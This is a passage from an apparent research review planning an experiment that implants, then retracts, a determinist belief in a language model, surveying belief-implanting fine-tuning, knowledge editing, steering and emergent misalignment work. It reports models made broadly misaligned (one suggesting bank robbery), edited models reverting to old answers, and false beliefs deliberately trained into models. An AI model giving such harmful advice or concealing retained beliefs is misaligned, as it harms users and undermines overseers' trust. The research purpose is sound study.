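where W₀ is the original matrix and BA is the product of two small matrices that hold everything the adapter learned. Without the adapter, BA is zero and W is W₀ again. The belief, any new character and any damage disappear together, so the reversal is no evidence for or against mediation. Removing the adapter is only good for checking the measurements. If support for retribution comes back at 56% rather than 60%, the missing four points show how noisy the questions are.

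Splitting the training between two adapters would be more informative. The experimenter first trains one adapter on essays that match the free-will documents in style and format but take no position on free will, then trains a second on the documents that assert determinism. Deleting only the second adapter keeps whatever the model learned from the style, including any calmer or kinder manner. But if the claim about determinism itself evokes a lenient character, deleting the second adapter removes that character too, and the experimenter still can't tell whether the moral shift depended on the belief or on the character.

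Knowledge editing makes much smaller changes. Instead of training on documents, it directly alters the weights that link a subject to a fact, so that a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Rome". Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, try to undo some of a model's edits and keep the others. They start with a standard decomposition of the edited matrix into a sum of simple parts, ranked by size:

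W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each part, u and v are lists of numbers and σ is the part's size. Earlier research found that the edits sit mostly in the largest parts, so deleting those parts removes all the edits at once. Jiang and colleagues keep the parts but multiply every number in u and v by its own factor between 0 and 1. They adjust the factors until the model's answers about the unwanted facts resemble those of a copy without the largest parts, with a penalty for changing how the model handles the rest of the prompt.

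In one test on GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019, answers on the edits meant to be kept matched the edited model's answers 74% of the time. Deleting the largest parts outright gave a match of only 21%, while a comparison method that edits the model again reached 85%.

This comes close to removing one belief and leaving the others alone, but it probably can't be used for a belief about free will. The method handles facts that link a subject to an object, and "nobody could have acted otherwise" does not fit that form. Slocum and colleagues broke complicated stories into single-sentence edits, but the models largely failed to use the edited facts in related tasks. A belief that a model doesn't use elsewhere is unlikely to change its view of punishment, so there would be no moral shift to reverse.

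An experimenter might still implant determinism with documents and then try to overwrite it with an edit. This is risky because an edited model can return to its old answer, as Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) show in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*. They edited models to give a new answer, such as Donald Trump as president of the United States, and the models did so when asked directly. But when the prompt first asked whether Joe Biden was the president, one model went back to Biden. When a Wikipedia summary of the old answer came before the question, Llama 3 8B returned to that answer in 72.53% of cases after one editing method and 70.33% after another. Xie and colleagues selected test cases that showed the problem, so these figures probably overstate how common it is. They traced the problem largely to particular attention heads, components that carry information from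 one part of the text to another, which still held the old answer.

An overwritten belief in determinism could come back in the same way. The model might say that people have free will when asked, then return to determinism when a question about a murderer mentions his brain chemistry.

### Steering against the belief

In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) used steering to make models doubt what they had just written. They also use the word "retraction", but to mean a model spontaneously taking back its own answer.

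Three models gave wrong answers that they could recognise as wrong. For example, a model asked for a politician born in New York City might name Hillary Clinton, although it correctly gives her birthplace as Chicago when asked separately. When the models continued writing after such an answer, they took it back at most 26% of the time. Truth probes applied to the models' activations at the moment of answering classified many of these wrong answers as correct, which may explain why the models seldom retracted them.

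To change this, Yang and Jia took a set of unrelated quiz questions and averaged a model's activations after correct answers (h⁺) and after incorrect ones (h⁻). The difference gives a direction,

v = h⁺ − h⁻

and they subtracted a multiple of v from the activations at the last token of the model's answer. The models then took back more than 70% of their answers. When Yang and Jia added v instead, the models took back almost none. The 70% includes correct answers, so steering made the models doubt whatever they had said, whether or not it was a mistake.

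This could make the retraction test very precise. Suppose the trained model, reasoning aloud about the murderer, writes that he could not have acted otherwise. The experimenter subtracts v only at the end of that sentence and lets the model continue. If the model retracts the claim and then concludes that the murderer deserves to suffer, the lenient verdict probably depended on the claim, because a lenient character would still be in the weights and the steering would have stopped before the model reached its verdict.

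Nobody seems to have tried this with an implanted belief. Yang and Jia studied the models' own wrong answers to short factual questions, and a doctrine that thousands of documents have reinforced may be harder to remove. The method also cannot be used if the model gives its verdict without first stating the claim.

The alternative is to compute a direction for determinism from the difference between the model's activations on determinist text and on text that affirms free will, then subtract it throughout the answer. This doesn't require the model to state its reasons, but the direction can represent much more than one belief. When Kim and colleagues steered models towards claiming consciousness, the models also began to attribute minds to nearly everything. Subtracting a direction for determinism might also remove the gentle tone of the determinist text used to compute it.

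Under either version, the belief returns when the steering stops. Steering can therefore show whether the model is using determinism when it answers, but not whether the moral view would survive if the belief were permanently removed.

### A belief that depends on a tag

An experimenter can also put the belief in a tag in the prompt, as Sutradhar and Roger did, and change it without retraining the model. They calculated the training error on the documents but not on the tag, so the model learned to use the tagged fact but not to write tags. They also mixed in ordinary requests that had no tag, an empty tag or a tag containing an irrelevant fact, paired with the original model's answers. This was meant to keep the trained model's behaviour normal when the prompt contained no relevant fact.

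The model succeeded only if it acted on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt, even in its reasoning. The original model often went along with a tagged fact too, but it almost always mentioned where the fact had come from. Training on only 100 facts gave a success rate of 65% on simple questions about new facts, compared with 86% for the full 10,000.

Sutradhar and Roger tested how well the beliefs resisted challenge by having a user ask the model whether it was sure, then claim that authoritative sources contradicted it. The model kept its claim more often than an untrained model with the fact in its prompt, but less often than models trained on documents about that one fact. It also did worse on questions that took the true fact for granted. They then added reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for using the fact without citing the tag. The model then resisted challenges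 better, but still not as well as the models trained on a single fact. They acknowledge that training against their own measure of belief makes it harder to trust.

They therefore also looked for signs of disbelief inside the model. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle of the network into words, and counted words such as "false" and "mistaken". These words came up often when the original model processed a false fact, but the trained model processed a tagged false fact much like a true one. So the trained model probably wasn't just pretending to believe the tagged facts, even though it gave in more easily.

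Withdrawing the belief by emptying the tag is as uninformative as deleting an adapter. An experimenter can insert "nobody could have acted otherwise", measure the moral answers, empty the tag and measure again. But emptying the tag restores both the weights and the prompt of the first stage, so the moral answers have to return to where they started, apart from random variation, whether or not the shift depended on the belief.

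The tag is more useful for comparing beliefs than for removing them. The experimenter could replace determinism with another claim that lenient people tend to make, perhaps about city planning, that has no bearing on what anyone deserves. If the model becomes equally lenient, the tag is probably evoking a character, but if only determinism has this effect, the model is more likely to be reasoning from it. Finding no moral shift at all would be harder to interpret, since the belief might be too weak.

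### Checking that the belief is gone

A model can deny a claim and still use it, so the experimenter can't rely on asking the model whether people have free will. The experimenter can instead repeat the tests that showed the model held the belief, as long as they contain no moral language.

- **Open questions.** A second model judges whether the retracted model's account of someone's decision treats it as one that could have gone differently.
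- **Indirect reasoning.** The experimenter describes a man who has just chosen tea over coffee. If the world could be rewound a thousand times to the moment before his choice, how often would he choose coffee? A model that still relies on determinism should answer that he never would.
- **Challenge.** A second model argues for determinism over four turns, and she counts how often the retracted model returns to its old belief.
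- **Truth probes.** She checks whether the model's activations treat "he could have chosen coffee" as true.

Questions about blame don't belong on this list, even though they are a natural place to look for determinism, because they measure the moral shift. If the experimenter also used them to measure the belief, a shift that persisted after the belief was gone would look like a failed retraction, and she could never observe the result the test is designed to find.

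Each score needs a standard to be compared against. *RESTOR*, a method for evaluating unlearning, compares the model with an ideal one that was never trained on the unwanted material. For facts from a model's original training, building that ideal model would mean repeating the whole training without them, which is far too expensive. In the free-will experiment, the untouched model already serves as the ideal. A retracted model should therefore match the untouched model's scores, even where its answers are mixed. If the untouched model accepts determinism in 30% of debates, a retracted model passes by also accepting it in 30%.

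It also helps to ask twice. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) tests an unlearned model for leftover knowledge by letting it answer, then either telling it the answer was wrong or asking it to reconsider. For free will, asking it to reconsider is better, because a model told that it is wrong may say the opposite. If the retracted model switches back to determinism much more often than the untouched one, some of the belief remains.

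Slocum and colleagues also checked for pretence by putting models in situations where a false answer would cause real harm. A model that was only pretending to believe a fact often dropped it, while models trained on documents tended to keep their subtle or plausible beliefs. This check would be hard to adapt to free will, since it is difficult to think of a case where someone gets hurt because a model is wrong about determinism.

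*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts*, an online research post, reports that this kind of training makes true and false statements harder for a simple truth probe to separate. A probe that worked on the original model could therefore give misleading results at the third stage. The experimenter should test the probe on ordinary facts at every stage and train a new one if its accuracy has dropped.

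The result can also depend on when she takes the reading. In Yang and Jia's experiments, the models' activations represented an answer as true even though the models could recognise it as false when asked separately. A model whose implanted belief has been retracted may likewise treat free will as real when asked directly, but as an illusion while deciding what a murderer deserves. She should therefore take a reading partway through its answers about punishment.

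Training can leave traces that don't indicate belief. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that researchers can often tell what a model was fine-tuned on by comparing its activations with the original model's, including after training on false facts. These traces reveal the topic of the training, which can be prominent whether or not the model believes a particular claim about it. When Slocum and colleagues asked models to name something they had recently learned, the models mentioned the implanted fact about as often when the question called it false as when it called it true. Retraction documents about free choice could make free will even more prominent in the activations, so finding the topic there would not mean that the retraction had failed.

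Direct and indirect tests may well give different results. Suppose that after the retraction, the model denies free will in 10% of direct answers but still relies on determinism in 60% of its answers to the rewinding questions, compared with 8% for the untouched model. Indirect questions like these should count for more than direct ones, because mediation is a claim about what the model uses in its reasoning. The experimenter should set the passing score for them before the retraction begins.

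## Do persona-level changes survive further training?

The retraction test can separate a belief-mediated change from a persona shift only if persona shifts usually survive the retraction. Most lasting ways of retracting a belief involve more fine-tuning, so the test depends on how well a new character survives further training. There seems to be no direct evidence about this for mild characters, such as a lenient one. Researchers have mostly studied emergent misalignment, where the new character is malicious and therefore easy to spot, and their results conflict.

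### Finding a persona inside a model

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how a persona shift works. (This is not the Wang whose team described synthetic document fine-tuning.) The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, using 6,000 questions with wrong answers for each. In every case the model became broadly misaligned. After training on bad advice about cars, it answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery. Training on correct answers had no such effect.

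To find out what had changed, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into features (2.1 million in this case), few of which are active at once.

1. They gave 44 test questions to the model before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen.
2. They took the top 1,000 and steered the original GPT-4o with each one. They kept the ten features that produced the most misaligned answers.
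3. They steered the misaligned models in the opposite direction to see whether the misalignment fell.
4. They read the texts that activated each of the ten features most strongly.

The feature with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The rise in this feature alone distinguished every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. Several of the other nine features were related to sarcasm.

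Their explanation is that GPT-4o learned characters during its original training, including some who give terrible advice. Strengthening such a character is an easy way to make the wrong answers in the fine-tuning data more probable, but that character also gives other harmful advice, such as robbing banks. The phrase "bad boy persona" even appeared in the chain of thought of some reasoning models that the team rewarded for bad answers.

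Documents that deny free will could strengthen a lenient character in the same way. An experimenter with a sparse autoencoder for her model could look for features that become more active after implanting, check by steering that they make the model more lenient, and see whether their activity falls again after retraction. This would measure the character without relying on the model's moral answers, and might detect a persona shift before those answers change. The toxic persona feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model still gave no misaligned answers to the test questions.

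### How easily the persona went away

Wang and colleagues then tried to reverse the change by training the misaligned model on secure code. The model was a GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. After 35 steps, or about 120 examples, the share of misaligned answers had fallen to 0.1%, a single ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice instead, which has nothing to do with code, reduced it to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

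This is a serious problem for the retraction test. If 120 examples on an unrelated subject can undo a persona shift, a retraction, which may involve thousands of documents, could remove the leniency regardless of what caused it. A reversal would then be weak evidence that the implanted belief mediated the shift.

But the realignment was incomplete across a broader set of misaligned behaviours. All of them became less common, though some had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the original subject comes closer to undoing the original training, while training on another subject mainly stops the misalignment from spreading. If they are right, retraction documents about free will are the kind most likely to undo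 the change in character as well, because they cover the original subject.

The format of the data may matter too. The realignment examples showed an assistant giving good answers, so they demonstrated the old character directly. Retraction documents written like textbooks or newspaper columns contain no assistant, so they may do much less to restore the old character.

It's also unclear whether a lenient character would disappear as easily as a malicious one. Developers train assistants heavily against malice, and a little training on good advice may be enough to restore the effects of that training. A kind, forgiving assistant is close to what developers want, so ordinary training examples would do little to make the model less lenient. On the other hand, a mild shift might need less training to undo because it is smaller. Wang and colleagues claim only that this type of misalignment is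 easy to reverse, and say their results don't show that light fine-tuning can fix every misaligned behaviour.

### Repeated cycles of good and bad advice

A later experiment casts doubt on whether models realign as quickly as they appear to. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in three rounds, first on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. They used 6,000 questions, each with a risky and a safe answer. A model that recovers fully in the second round should respond to the third as it did to the first, but if traces of the earlier training remain, it might respond more strongly or more weakly.

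At first, realignment looked even faster than OpenAI had found. Misalignment rose sharply in the first round and fell after about 40 safe examples. It then stayed low through the third round, as though the safe advice had made the model immune. The same happened with both a minimal adapter and a much larger one.

The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. They shortened the safe answers to a similar length and repeated the cycle, and this time the realigned model became misaligned again. They saw similar trends with medical advice.

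It is less clear what this shows about realignment itself, because Rao and colleagues describe the result in two ways. In their summary, they say that the apparent rapid realignment largely disappears once the lengths match. In their account of the experiment, they claim only that a realigned model can become misaligned again, and they still describe a trend of realignment after the change. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* takes the narrower view, that matching the lengths removed the apparent immunity but not the misalignment itself.

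If rapid realignment was mostly an effect of answer length, persona shifts are harder to undo than the OpenAI results suggest, and a reversal in the retraction test is better evidence of mediation. If only the immunity disappeared, a persona shift can still fade within a few dozen examples. In either case, answer length strongly affected whether the character returned, even though it has no moral content, which is a good reason to match the length of retraction documents to the originals.

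Inspecting the adapter's weights would not have shown whether the character was still there. Earlier researchers had reported that an adapter's direction turns suddenly as misalignment appears. Rao and colleagues saw one such turn, around step 200 of the first round, but it did not coincide with the change in the model's answers. In later rounds the direction kept fluctuating, whether the model was becoming more or less misaligned.

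### Editing the character out

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that three attempts to remove a character by directly changing the weights of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct all failed, although this method might seem more precise than further training.

The author first located the character in the model's activations before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read the same reply twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as careful. Because the reply was identical, any difference in the activations came from the description of the speaker. Repeating this for many replies gave a small set of directions, called a persona subspace, which was largely the same for replies on four unrelated subjects.

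Removing these directions from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random set of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. Adding these directions to the untouched model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. Removing them also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was being trained on, so it may have prevented the model from representing any bad character.

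Once the model was misaligned, the character was much harder to remove. Taking the directions out of the activations while the model answered reduced misalignment by only 36%. The three weight edits did no better:

- One tried to separate the general disposition from the mere ability to depict a bad character, and remove only the disposition. The ability fell by more than the disposition did.
- Another subtracted the persona directions from everything that fine-tuning had added to the weights. They made up only 0.3% of that change, and subtracting them did not reduce misalignment.
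- The last cleared the directions from the weights that write into the model's activations. When the author then injected the persona again, the edited model responded to the same dose as the unedited one.

However, these failures don't show that a persona shift would survive retraction. All three edits used the same translation from activations to weights, which was almost unrelated to where fine-tuning had stored the change. Further training can adjust all the weights that matter, including any the edits missed. The tests also measured only the probability the model gave to misaligned answers, without collecting any actual answers.

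The injection test would be useful after a retraction, though. Suppose support for retribution returns to 57%. The experimenter could then inject a lenient direction into both the retracted model and the untouched one, increasing its strength until each becomes clearly more lenient. If the retracted model needs a much weaker injection, the retraction has probably hidden the character rather than removed it.

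### Adapters and full fine-tuning

Whether training produces a persona shift at all depends partly on how many weights it can change. In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. When they used an adapter, 3.4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Training all the weights on the same code reduced this to 0.3%, about the same as after training on secure code. The result held across four training runs of each kind.

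The rate of misaligned answers also depended on the adapter's rank, which is the number of independent directions in which it can change each weight matrix. At rank 1, the smallest possible, 10.4% of answers were misaligned, compared with 1.3% at rank 64. The model tended to get better at writing insecure code as the rank increased.

Drake and Eberstadt attribute this to capacity. A small adapter has too little capacity to learn a separate skill of writing insecure code, so the easiest solution is to strengthen a character that already exists in the model and would write such code. With more capacity, training can build the narrow skill alone. The activations support this explanation, since they moved towards the misaligned persona under the smallest adapter and slightly away from it under full fine-tuning.

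However, this pattern does not hold generally. Bad medical advice produced about 22% misaligned answers even under full fine-tuning. The researchers attribute this to the distance between the training data and the persona in the model's representations. Advice that openly harms people is presumably closer to the persona than code with a hidden flaw. In the 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of the model, misalignment from insecure code stayed low at every rank.

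When the researchers tried to prevent the persona shift by steering a smaller model away from the persona while training it on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%. Steering in random directions did not increase them. Retraction training that pushes against a lenient character could similarly make the model more lenient.

These experiments don't include realignment after training, so they provide no direct evidence of how long a persona shift lasts. But they do show that it's risky to assume a result from one method will hold for another. The OpenAI team used full fine-tuning, while Rao and colleagues used adapters on a much smaller model, and these differences could explain part of their disagreement.

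An experimenter could also look for a persona shift by varying the adapter rank. She would implant determinism with adapters of rank 1, 8 and 64, adjusting the training so that all three models deny free will equally often. If leniency shrinks as the rank grows, it probably came from a persona that the smaller adapters drew on. If leniency stays the same, that is weak evidence that the belief mediates it, because some persona shifts appear at any rank.

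### When the model can no longer keep its characters apart

Costa and Vicente argue that emergent misalignment damages a model's ability to represent distinct characters, in addition to any change in which character it adopts. They call this damage persona-model collapse. Their main evidence comes from questionnaires, on which misaligned models gave more extreme and less repeatable answers.

They also compared the misaligned models with untouched models playing openly toxic characters. In character, the untouched models gave low ratings to the importance of care and fairness, while most of the misaligned models, answering as themselves, gave high ratings to nearly everything. So adopting a toxic character's values doesn't explain the misaligned models' answers well. A general loss of ability doesn't explain them well either, since none of the four model families did detectably worse on a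 standard knowledge test.

The researchers recorded Qwen3-235B's activations for 1,000 different characters and measured how many independent directions the characters varied along. Simply shifting all the characters towards villainy would not change this score. At the final layer, the score fell by 10.5% after training on insecure code, about 7 percentage points more than after training on secure code. Averaged over all layers, though, the difference was only half a percentage point, so this is modest evidence.

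Costa and Vicente did not retrain their models on good data, and it's unknown whether further training would rebuild the lost distinctions. A retracted model could therefore endorse retribution in 57% of cases on average but answer the same case differently each time. Asking every question ten times at each stage would reveal this. The size of the variation is also informative, because answers that varied after harmless training mostly moved by one point on the six-point scale, while those that varied after training on insecure code often moved by two or more.

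### Does the belief belong to the character?

Even if a persona shift usually survives further training, the test also requires that an experimenter can remove the belief without changing the character. Experiments with truth probes suggest that whether this is possible depends on how deeply the model has taken on the character.

Sturgeon and colleagues challenged their role-playing models on the historical figures' false beliefs, such as Darwin's belief that a substance called the aether carries light through space. They opened the conversation with the claim, written as the model's own statement, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The model trained to play Darwin usually backed down while staying in character. In one published exchange, it said that it was not a physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty.

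Qwen 3 8B defended these beliefs 17% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B 14%. The researchers then challenged misaligned versions of both models in the same way on false claims about 13 topics, such as the claim that Pol Pot's evacuation of Cambodia's cities did no harm. The misaligned Llama defended the claims 56% of the time and the misaligned Qwen 43%.

General stubbornness does not fully explain the misaligned models' stronger commitment to the falsehoods, since Llama defended ordinary true statements only 35% of the time. Llama also reasoned from the false claims in its answers to 82% of follow-up questions, compared with 35% for the historical role-play. The truth probes showed the same gap, which remained when the researchers gave a role-playing model the same amount of training.

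One weakness of the comparison is that the two groups of models were given different claims. A model may easily drop the claim that the aether exists because it has firmly learned that there is none, whereas a claim that some atrocity was justified mixes fact with moral judgement. The probe scores are also only loosely related to behaviour. Among the role-playing models, the correlation between a claim's probe score and whether the model would defend it was just 0.21.

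More intensive character training also made Llama deny modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. A deep enough change of character can therefore lead a model to reject claims it used to accept, as well as the reverse.

If the free-will documents produce only a shallow character, the model should stop denying free will when mildly challenged, and a retraction would remove that opinion but leave the rest of the character intact. If the character is deeper, retracting determinism might weaken all of it, or the character might lead the model to deny free will again as soon as the retraction ends.

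Before retracting anything, the experimenter can test whether the documents changed more than the model's beliefs about free will. She lists factual claims that lenient people tend to accept but that have no bearing on free will, such as that long prison sentences never deter crime, and makes sure none of them appear in the documents. If the model now defends these claims and reasons from them, the documents have probably given it a wider outlook in which determinism is only one part. If only its beliefs about free will have changed, she has a better chance of removing them on their own.

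### What Qwen3 believes and what is true

*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes a more direct way to separate a character's belief from the model's own. The researchers tested whether Qwen3-32B is the assistant it presents or predicts what that assistant would say. If it is predicting the assistant, it should reproduce the assistant's mistakes even when the model has the correct information.

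They used about 20,000 documents for each claim that Qwen3 supposedly gets wrong. One was an obscure biochemical claim that lipoic acid plays no part in how a certain enzyme works. They then asked 16 questions, half about what Qwen3 believes and half about the chemistry. They repeated the questions under different system prompts, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. In some prompts they told the model that it was Qwen3, in one they told it to role-play Qwen3, and in another they told it that it was Claude, a different company's assistant.

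Under every prompt, the model answered that Qwen3 believes the claim. But it treated the claim as true mostly when the prompt gave it Qwen3's name, and most often with role-play prompts. When the researchers put the documents in the prompt instead of training the model on them, it accepted that Qwen3 held the belief but did not adopt it.

Claims that could hurt someone had less effect. One set of documents said that Qwen3 wrongly believes a toxic gas forms only at industrial temperatures. The model adopted this false belief less often than the harmless ones, even when the documents attributed it to Qwen3 by name. Perhaps its character includes a concern for safety that makes it less likely to adopt such mistakes, but the researchers acknowledge that the harmful claims may just have been less plausible.

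There were exceptions among the harmless claims too. The model hardly picked up a claim about haemoglobin. The documents also described Qwen3 as thinking that the Great Wall is visible from space, and the model repeated this as often under Claude's name as under its own. The researchers had expected a stronger effect overall and call their findings a negative result. They conclude that Qwen3-32B mostly behaves as the assistant itself, and only to some extent as a predictor of it. They also note that a model may treat "You are Qwen3" as an instruction to act as Qwen3 is supposed to.

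So the same weights can encode both that a character believes a claim and that the claim is false. An experimenter can therefore ask the questions about free will and punishment under several names at all three stages. If the model denies free will under every name but is lenient only as Qwen3, the leniency probably comes from the assistant's character. If it denies free will and is lenient only as Qwen3, the belief may be part of that character, and retracting it is likely to change other parts of the character too. The experimenter should also let the model reason before answering in some trials. In the biochemistry experiment, the false claim took more than 3,000 training steps to reach the same score with reasoning that it reached in 500 steps without.

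### Measuring persistence before relying on it

How well a persona shift survives seems to depend on the model, the training method, how deep the character goes, and the length of the answers in the data. None of these experiments gives a figure that would apply to a lenient character, so an experimenter has to measure persistence for the model and retraction method she plans to use.

She can do this with a model that is lenient but has never been trained on determinism. She trains a copy of the untouched model on conversations with a warm, forgiving assistant who never mentions free will, and stops when support for retribution has fallen from 60% to 40%. She then trains the copy on the same retraction documents she will use in the main experiment. The copy has no implanted belief to retract, so any recovery in its support for retribution must come from some other effect of the retraction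 training.

If this character's support for retribution rises only to 42%, the retraction leaves the character mostly intact, and a return to 57% in the main experiment would be good evidence that the shift depended on the belief. If it rises to 55%, the retraction removes leniency whatever its source, and the experimenter needs a narrower method. She should use the same adapter rank as in the main experiment and repeat the measurement with several seeds.

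Implanting determinism may produce no persona shift at all, since Wu and colleagues' models took on new beliefs with almost no sign of emergent misalignment. But the check is still worth running, because without it a reversal would be ambiguous.

The lenient copy may also be a poor match for whatever character the free-will documents produce. A few hundred conversations might teach it a shallow role that disappears more easily than the deeper change 40,000 documents might make. The experimenter could train one copy lightly and another intensively on the lenient character, then compare both with the main model on the challenge questions and truth probes. If leniency survives the retraction in only one copy, she should rely on the copy that more closely resembles the main model.

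## How can retraction training mislead, and which controls catch it?

The lenient copy guards against attributing a recovery to the loss of the belief when the retraction documents would have produced it in any lenient model. Retraction training can mislead in several other ways, either by making the moral shift look dependent on the belief when it wasn't or by hiding a real dependence.

Suppose the experimenter makes two copies of the model she trained to deny free will. She trains one on the retraction documents, with the same result as before. Denial of free will falls from 85% to 10%, and support for retribution rises from 40% to 57%, a reversal fraction (R) of 0.85. She trains the other on the same amount of text about gardening and bridge-building, which never mentions choice or punishment. This copy still denies free will in 80% of its answers, but its support for retribution rises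 to 52%, so R is 0.60 even though the belief has barely changed. She can therefore attribute only the remaining 0.25, or 5 of the 20 lost points, to removing the belief. Without the gardening copy, she would have attributed all 17 recovered points to it.

### Recoveries that have nothing to do with the belief

Training on text about gardening could plausibly produce a 12-point recovery. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) trained small open models on misaligned answers and then on harmless ones. Misalignment fell steeply within a few steps of harmless training, however long the misaligned training had lasted. They also trained models to answer malicious requests safely, then trained them on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers with no particular connection to safety. The models became less safe again.

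However, the researchers had already trained every model on Alpaca before the experiment, to teach basic instruction-following, so it was not neutral text for these models. The loss of safety could therefore come from further training of any kind or from a return to familiar text. In the free-will experiment, either effect would look like dependence on the belief. A copy trained on neutral text catches both, as long as that text matches the retraction documents in length, amount and format. Everyday assistant conversations would be a poor choice because they might move the model back towards its original assistant training more than the retraction documents do. The experimenter would then subtract too much from the retraction's measured effect.

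Huang and colleagues also have a theory of when this drift is strong. In its simplest form, if a is the share of answers that show the trained behaviour, each training step changes a in proportion to

a(1 − a) × (D − a·N₁ + (1 − a)·N₀)

D is the pull of the new training data, and is close to zero for unrelated text. N₁ measures how narrow the model's range of answers is when it shows the trained behaviour, and N₀ measures the same when it doesn't. Each is a sum of squared probabilities, so it equals 1 if the model always continues in the same way. Suppose a model behaves as trained 90% of the time and N₀ is 0.2. If its training used one fixed template, so that N₁ is 0.8, the bracket is −0.70. If its training was varied and N₁ is 0.2, the bracket is −0.16, and the behaviour fades less than a quarter as fast.

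Their experiments fit this prediction. At the same level of safety, models trained on narrower sets of safe answers lost their safety faster, including when the later training was on Alpaca. But the researchers couldn't measure the two forces directly, and they claim only that the results are consistent with the theory.

If they are right, the variety of the training data also matters for the lenient copy. If the experimenter teaches leniency with a few hundred similar conversations but determinism with 40,000 varied documents, the copy's leniency may fade sooner for that reason alone. She would then wrongly conclude that her retraction wipes out lenient characters in general.

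Retraction documents can also teach the moral view directly, if some of them add that people who choose freely must answer for what they do. A sham model controls for this. At the implanting stage it gets documents in the same style that are neutral on free will, and at the third stage it gets the real retraction documents. It has no implanted belief to lose, so if its support for retribution rises from 60% to 63% after the third stage, the retraction documents themselves are raising it.

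Differences in the length and style of the training texts are harder to notice. The rapid realignment that Rao and colleagues first observed turned out to depend on the length of the safe answers. A retracted model that has learned to write longer answers might hedge more about punishment, or a judge might read its longer answers differently. The best protection is to produce every set of texts with the same procedure. Sutradhar and Roger had a language model write documents in six registers, from encyclopedic to casual, at three target lengths (110, 280 and 520 words) and with four ways of presenting the fact, such as stating it outright or mentioning it in passing. An experimenter can use the same combinations to produce texts about free choice for one copy of the model and about gardening for another, and can also compare the lengths of the models' answers.

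The topic of the documents may matter more than the position they take. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an experiment with a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers trained one version on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, trained another on the same number about AI systems that behave badly, and gave a third no extra documents. All three then went through the same reasoning training. On every chat test of alignment, the first two versions scored at least as high as the third. They scored about the same as each other on all but two tests, and on one of those two, the version trained on documents about bad behaviour did better.

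If the researchers had trained only on the good examples, they might well have credited those examples with the result. They suggest instead that both sets of documents made alignment a more prominent topic for the model. The third version got no replacement text, so the extra training may also have contributed.

Documents about free will could similarly make a model reason more carefully about what people deserve, whichever side they take. An easy check is to train another copy on more documents that deny free will. If its support for retribution also rises, the retraction documents' message did not cause the recovery. The experimenter can also make the topic less prominent. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports that using fewer documents, or mixing in unrelated text, reduces the bias in a model's activations towards the implanted material.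 Any unrelated text has to go into every document set, because it may cause some recovery itself.

### Real dependence that the test misses

If retraction training only hides the belief, the model's continued leniency will look independent of it. The indirect questions and repeated challenges described earlier are the main control for this.

The retraction may also work only on questions that resemble the retraction documents. In OpenAI's experiment, the three versions differed in the expected order on multiple-choice questions that had been used to write the documents. They differed less on questions from an AI safety textbook, and the differences mostly disappeared in conversation and in tasks where the model acts as an agent. A retracted model could likewise affirm free will in a philosophy quiz and still rely on determinism when it decides on a punishment. Some of the belief questions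 should therefore use the same cases as the punishment questions. For example, if one case involves a burglary, the experimenter could ask whether the burglar, with the same history and the same brain, could have walked past the house.

Mayne and colleagues' results suggest that debunking documents may also strengthen the belief they deny. This is easy to spot if denial of free will stays near 85%. It is harder to spot if the model learns to answer direct questions with "that doctrine is false" but otherwise becomes more familiar with the doctrine. Sutradhar and Roger ended their document-writing procedure with an editing pass that removed any hint of the true fact, and a retraction could use the same kind of pass to remove every hint of determinism. An experimenter who also wants to try an explicit debunking should give it to a separate copy of the model and compare the two copies on the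 indirect questions.

Training can also spoil the moral measure by making the model's replies incoherent. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 web documents that they had cleaned up and recast as answers to questions. Afterward, 59% or 83% of the model's replies to their test questions were incoherent, depending on the learning rate (how far each step of training moves the weights).

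Such damage affects the reversal fraction differently depending on how the answers are scored. If the punishment questions offer only yes and no, a model that answers at random endorses retribution half the time. Its score rises from 40% to 50% and R is 0.5, even though the model no longer has a view. If the answers are open-ended and the judge counts rambling as a failure to endorse retribution, the score falls below 40% and the shift looks completely independent of the belief. The experimenter should report the rate of incoherent answers for every copy at every stage. She should also include moral questions with an obvious answer, such as whether it is wrong to torture a child for fun, and treat a drop on those as a sign that the punishment score is no longer usable.

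### Losing track of what is real

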